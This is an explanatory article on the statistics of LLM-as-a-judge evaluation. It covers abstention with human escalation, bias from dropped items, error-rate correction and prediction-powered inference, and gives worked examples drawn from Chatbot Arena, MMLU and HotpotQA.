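Jung and colleagues ran an experiment with a target of 85% agreement with human labels. GPT-4 agreed with the human label on 78.5% of pairs when it judged every pair. Their sequence of three judges, which could abstain, decided 63.2% of pairs and agreed with the human label on 85.8% of those. The table converts these results to 1,000 pairs and assumes that people label correctly.

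| Approach | Human labels | Wrong labels left | Human labels per error avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept every GPT-4 verdict | 0 | 215 | – |
| Accept GPT-4's verdicts, but have people label 368 random pairs | 368 | 136 | 4.7 |
| Escalate the 368 pairs on which the judges abstain | 368 | 90 | 2.9 |
| Have people label everything | 1,000 | 0 | 4.7 |

Escalation takes fewer human labels per error removed than random labeling because the judges abstain mostly on pairs that GPT-4 is more likely to get wrong. If the sequence is about as accurate as GPT-4 on the pairs it decides, GPT-4 would be wrong on about 34% of the escalated pairs and 14% of the rest. Removing the last 90 errors requires labeling the other 632 pairs as well, or seven labels per error.

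The figure of 2.9 depends on three assumptions:

- People label the escalated pairs correctly. If they instead err as often as individual labelers departed from the majority in the relabeled sample (18.5% on abstained pairs, 9.8% on decided ones), escalation costs about 6.4 labels per error avoided and random labeling about 12. These are rough figures, because the relabeling used a 90% target.
- Calibration is free. Adding 500 calibration labels to a batch of 10,000 pairs raises the cost to 3.1.
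- The new pairs come from the same chatbots as the calibration pairs. With new chatbots, coverage falls to 55.4% and the cost rises to about 3.4.

The sequence also cost 43% less in API fees than running GPT-4 on every pair with the same number of simulated annotators, because GPT-4 gave only 17.5% of the accepted verdicts.

Filtering verdicts by uncalibrated confidence scores is hardly better than accepting them all. When Jung and colleagues accepted every GPT-4 verdict with a confidence of at least 0.85, those verdicts covered 95.2% of pairs and met the 85% target in only 0.1% of splits.

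### When unfiltered judging is enough

A judge whose overall error is within the target, such as GPT-4 on Chatbot Arena with a 25% limit, does not need to abstain. The user still needs some human labels to find this out. On a random sample of 500 pairs, a judge passes the binomial test for a 25% limit if it makes at most 112 errors. A judge with GPT-4's error rate would pass about 70% of the time.

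Accepting every verdict also makes sense when a wrong label costs the user less than two human labels. Even a judge that guesses between two answers is right half the time, so replacing its guess with a human label removes half an error on average. Avoiding one error therefore takes at least two human labels, unless the judge's least confident verdicts are worse than chance.

### Why dropping abstained items can bias an average

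Dropping the items on which the judge abstains requires no human labels beyond those used for calibration, but it can favor the wrong model. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt warn in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (2024) that abstention introduces its own bias if it correlates with the evaluated model's performance.

Suppose two models each answer 600 easy and 400 hard questions. Both get 90% of the easy ones right, but model A gets 40% of the hard ones right and model B gets 30%. The judge's verdicts are always correct, but it abstains on 100 of A's hard answers and 300 of B's, perhaps because B's answers are harder to check. The answers it abstains on are otherwise typical of the hard ones.

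| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 70% | 66% |
| Abstained answers | 100 | 300 |
| Correct among the decided answers | 660 of 900 | 570 of 700 |
| Accuracy without the abstained answers | 73.3% | 81.4% |

The weaker model now leads by eight points, even though every accepted verdict is correct for both models. A reliability target doesn't prevent this, because it limits only the errors among accepted verdicts. Such a difference in abstention is realistic. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, Qwen3-14B abstained on 14% of one model's HotpotQA answers and 47% of another's.

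Labeling all 400 abstained answers would fix the comparison, but a random sample of them is enough. If people label 50 abstained answers from each model, the user can weight the two parts by their size:

- average = coverage × average on decided items + (1 − coverage) × human average on the sampled abstained items

For model B, this gives 0.7 × 81.4% + 0.3 × 30%, or 66%. Sampling error would usually be less than four points. Real judges also make mistakes on the items they decide, so an accurate average requires human labels on some of those items too.

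### Correcting an average with the judge's error rates

Dorner and colleagues show that a judge with 85% agreement can still give an average score up to 15 points too high or too low if all its mistakes go in one direction. In the worst case, its ranking of two models is reliable only if they are more than 30 points apart.

The ranking can even reverse when a judge grades models that are better than itself. Suppose a judge answers 84 of 100 yes/no questions correctly and its answers are used as the answer key. One model gets those 84 and five others right, and a second gets those 84 and ten others right. Each extra correct answer contradicts the key, so the first model scores 95% and the better one scores 90%. Dorner and colleagues found a milder version of this on MMLU, where the ranking of ten leading models changed substantially when Llama-3-70B, with 79% accuracy, supplied the answer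 key.

To correct such errors, the user has the judge score everything and has people label a random sample. The sample gives two rates:

- sensitivity, the share of truly correct answers that the judge marks correct
- specificity, the share of truly incorrect answers that the judge marks incorrect

The share of answers that the judge marks correct includes real successes that it recognizes and failures that it misses:

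- judge's score = sensitivity × true score + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true score)

Solving for the true score gives the correction:

- true score = (judge's score + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) takes this formula from a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen on screening tests. Suppose a judge has 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity and marks 66% of a model's answers correct. The corrected score is (0.66 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.70 − 1), or 60%. The same judge would give 72% to a model whose true score is 70%, shrinking the ten-point gap between the two models to six.

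Corrections can be much larger in practice. In *The RAT*, von Däniken, Saaro and colleagues (2026) studied systems that look up passages and then write an answer. On HotpotQA, GPT-4o-mini marked 57% of Apertus 8B's answers as correct, but only 30.4% were correct according to the labels. The judge accepted 88% of the correct answers and 43% of the incorrect ones, so the formula gives (0.57 − 0.43) / (0.88 − 0.43), or 31%. The two rates probably come from the same answers as the score, in which case a close match is expected. The labels required an exact match with a reference answer, so some of the answers the judge appeared to accept wrongly may be correct but worded differently.

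### When human labels alone are more precise

The user could also skip the judge and average the human labels. This is often the better choice. Suppose people label 200 random items and the judge from the first example scores a very large number. If the true score is 60%, the 95% margins of error are roughly:

| Method | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| Average of the 200 human labels | ±6.8 points |
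| Error-rate formula | ±8.6 points |
| Weighted combination of human and judge scores | ±5.3 points |

The error-rate formula does worst because it uses the human labels only to estimate the judge's error rates. It then divides by 0.6, which magnifies any mistake in those estimates.

The weighted combination starts from the human average and uses the judge to check whether the sample was unusually easy or hard:

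- estimate = human average on the sample + w × (judge's average on all items − judge's average on the sample)

Suppose people mark 62% of the sample correct, while the judge marks 69% of the sample and 66% of all items correct. The sample seems slightly easier than the full set, so the estimate should be lower than 62%. The best weight w in this example is about 0.64, which gives an estimate of 60.1%. This is a form of prediction-powered inference, a general method for combining a few true labels with many predictions. Dorner and colleagues prove that, with the best weight, this method is never less precise than the human labels alone, and that no other unbiased method that uses only yes/no scores and a random human sample is more precise.

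The number of human labels each method needs depends on ρ, the correlation between the judge's scores and the human labels. With unlimited judge scores, the weighted combination needs 1 − ρ² times as many human labels as human-only evaluation for the same precision. The error-rate formula needs (1 − ρ²)/ρ² times as many. The table applies these formulas to a true score of 50% and a judge that is equally accurate on correct and incorrect answers.

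| Judge's accuracy | Labels needed, human-only | Labels needed, weighted combination | Labels needed, error-rate formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 100 | 84 | 525 |
| 78.5% | 100 | 68 | 208 |
| 85.4% | 100 | 50 | 100 |
| 90% | 100 | 36 | 56 |
| 95% | 100 | 19 | 23 |

Lee and colleagues derive the same break-even point for the error-rate formula. When sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 85.4% for the formula to beat human-only evaluation with the same number of human labels. Even when both are 90%, the formula does better only if the true score is between about 17% and 83%.

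None of the seven judges tested on Chatbot Arena, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 3 Flash, was accurate enough to reach the break-even point, though the stronger judges came closer. On AlpacaEval, GPT-4.1-mini passed the break-even point for estimating GPT-4's win rate, so the result depends on the task as well as the judge.

Newer judges might pass on Chatbot Arena, but disagreement among people limits how much they can gain.

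Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) also compare the two kinds of correction in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* and derive conditions under which prediction-powered methods are strictly more precise. The error-rate formula has the advantage that it still works when the human-labeled sample has a different share of correct answers from the model being scored. Suppose the judge from the first example scores a model whose true score is 50%, but the human labels come from an older model with a true score of 25%. Basic prediction-powered inference, with w set to 1, would estimate 40%, while the error-rate formula would still give 50% on average.

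This advantage depends on the judge having the same sensitivity and specificity for both models. A newer model's mistakes may be harder to spot, which would lower the judge's specificity. Collecting a fresh random sample for each model is therefore safer, and the weighted combination is then the better method.

### Effects on a ranking

Lee and colleagues also tested whether the error-rate formula recovers the true ranking of six chatbots by their win rates on Chatbot Arena. They repeated the test on 100 random splits of the data.

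| Judge | Share of pairs used for calibration | Splits with the exact ranking, raw scores | Splits with the exact ranking, corrected scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10% | 0% | 37% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 7% | 40% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10% | 86% | 46% |
| GPT-4.1 | 40% | 61% | 75% |

The correction helped the two judges whose raw rankings were usually wrong. GPT-4.1's raw ranking was usually right, and the correction made it less reliable until the calibration set was larger, because the noise from a small sample outweighed the reduction in bias.

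Some of the chatbots were also too close to separate with so few labels. Alpaca-13B's true win rate was 35.8% and FastChat-T5's was 30.0%, a gap of about six points. With GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, the 95% confidence intervals for the corrected win rates were 18 to 27 points wide. The results don't include a ranking from the calibration labels alone, which would show whether the judge helped.

### Why a judge saves at most half the labels on frontier models

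Many evaluations aim to score a new model that is better than any available judge. Dorner and colleagues prove that a judge can then save at most half of the human labels, however many verdicts it gives. The result has four premises:

- People and the judge both give each item a yes/no score.
- People label a random sample of the items that the average covers.
- The estimate is unbiased and uses only the scores, without looking at what the items contain.
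- The judge agrees with the human score on at least half of the items, but no more often than the evaluated model succeeds.

Together these premises imply that ρ² is at most 0.5, because a strong model makes so few mistakes that the judge's own mistakes easily outnumber them. For example, if a model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly and the judge agrees with the human score on 850, then in the best case the judge catches all 100 wrong answers and rejects 150 correct ones, which saves a third of the human labels. If the judge instead rejects 100 correct answers and misses 50 wrong ones, it saves only 11% of the labels, with the same agreement rate.

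The limit also means that the error-rate formula can't beat human-only evaluation under these premises, since it needs ρ² to be above 0.5.

The fourth premise is the most likely to fail. Checking an answer can be much easier than producing it, so a judge may agree with people more often than the model succeeds. The judge may also be the stronger model. If it makes half as many mistakes as the evaluated model, the limit on savings rises from half to three-quarters of the labels. A developer who tests a small, cheap model with a frontier judge could save much more labeling than one who tests a new flagship model.

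Win rates usually don't meet the fourth premise either, because a typical model wins about half of its comparisons and most judges agree with people more often than that. Larger savings are then possible in principle, but with a 50% win rate and balanced errors, saving more than half of the labels requires a judge that agrees with people over 85.4% of the time. On MT-Bench, Dorner and colleagues found that GPT-4 could save close to half of the labels for some of the six models, but never more than half.

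The limit also mostly held on MMLU. Savings exceeded half only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama-2-7B, and were often far lower. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its yes/no verdicts increased savings somewhat. With Llama-3.1-405B as the judge, the saving rose to slightly more than half when evaluating Llama-3-70B, which is five points less accurate than the judge. It stayed below half for Claude 3.5, which is stronger than the judge.

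Using the items' content can also help, for example by grouping them and correcting each group separately. But in tests by Dorner and colleagues, this rarely saved more than half of the labels for frontier models, compared with grouping the items and using human labels alone.

### The diminishing value of more judge labels

Von Däniken and colleagues tested whether thousands of cheap judge labels could substitute for more human labels. They started with 200 human-labeled items and added items that only GPT-4o-mini had labeled. They then estimated two averages for Apertus 8B on HotpotQA, the share of correct answers and the rate of policy adherence. Policy adherence is the share of cases where the system answered correctly after finding the right passages or declined to answer after failing to find them.

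| Added judge-labeled items | Width of the 95% interval, policy adherence | Width of the 95% interval, correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.094 | 0.125 |
| 500 | 0.084 | 0.118 |
| 5,000 | 0.080 | 0.115 |

The width of an interval shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so these figures can be converted into human labels. For policy adherence, the 5,000 added items narrowed the interval about as much as 75 extra human-labeled items would have, and the first 500 accounted for about 50 of those 75. For correct answers, all 5,000 were equivalent to about 35 human-labeled items. The average error of the estimates hardly changed.

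The judge's error rates explain the result for correct answers. A sensitivity of 88% and a specificity of 57% give a ρ² of only about 0.17. Even with unlimited verdicts, 200 human labels are equivalent to at most about 242. Improving the result would have required a better judge rather than more verdicts from the same one.

*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) uses the same relationship to plan sample sizes. If an evaluation needs 200 human labels without a judge and ρ² is 0.7, people must label about 93 items when the judge scores 400, or 65 when it scores 2,000. They must label at least 60 however many items the judge scores.

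A ρ² of 0.7 is optimistic for preference data. GPT-4's 78.5% agreement on Chatbot Arena would give a ρ² of about 0.33 if its mistakes were balanced and the true score were near 50%. A user who assumed 0.7 and collected only 65 human labels would get the precision of about 95 labels instead of the expected 200. Estimating ρ² from a small pilot sample and planning for a somewhat lower value would reduce this risk.

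Kim also considers labeling more items where the judge is less reliable. In one example, 500 items have a ρ² of 0.8 and 500 have a ρ² of 0.3. The plan with the fewest labels has people label 6.5% of the first group and 12.1% of the second, 94 items in total. Labeling the same share of both groups requires about 101, so the gain is small. Even with a much larger difference between groups, the gain reached only 12.9%.

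Unlike escalation, this plan still has people label some items on which the judge is confident, because those verdicts may be biased too.

### Choosing between item labels and an average

Abstention with escalation suits uses where each label matters, such as grading students, filtering harmful answers or building a labeled dataset. On 10,000 Chatbot Arena pairs at the 85% target, it would take about 4,000 human labels, including calibration, and leave about 8.5% of the labels wrong. Accepting every AI verdict would leave 21.5% wrong.

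Estimating a single win rate takes far fewer human labels with a random sample and the weighted combination than with escalation. Estimating a win rate near 50% to within five points takes about 384 human labels without a judge and about 260 with one like GPT-4. These numbers stay nearly the same for 100,000 pairs, while escalation would need about 37,000 human labels. Escalation also leaves the win rate uncertain, because if 8.5% of the labels are wrong, it could shift by up to 8.5 points if all the errors favored the same model.

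A leaderboard needs such a sample for every model, so 20 models would take about 5,200 human labels. Estimating a win rate to within one percentage point takes about 6,500 human labels even with the judge's verdicts, so people still have to do much of the labeling when the top models are nearly tied.

Users who need both good labels and an accurate average can escalate the abstained items and have people check a random sample of the accepted verdicts. In the Chatbot Arena example, 300 such checks would be enough to correct a large dataset's average to within about three points.
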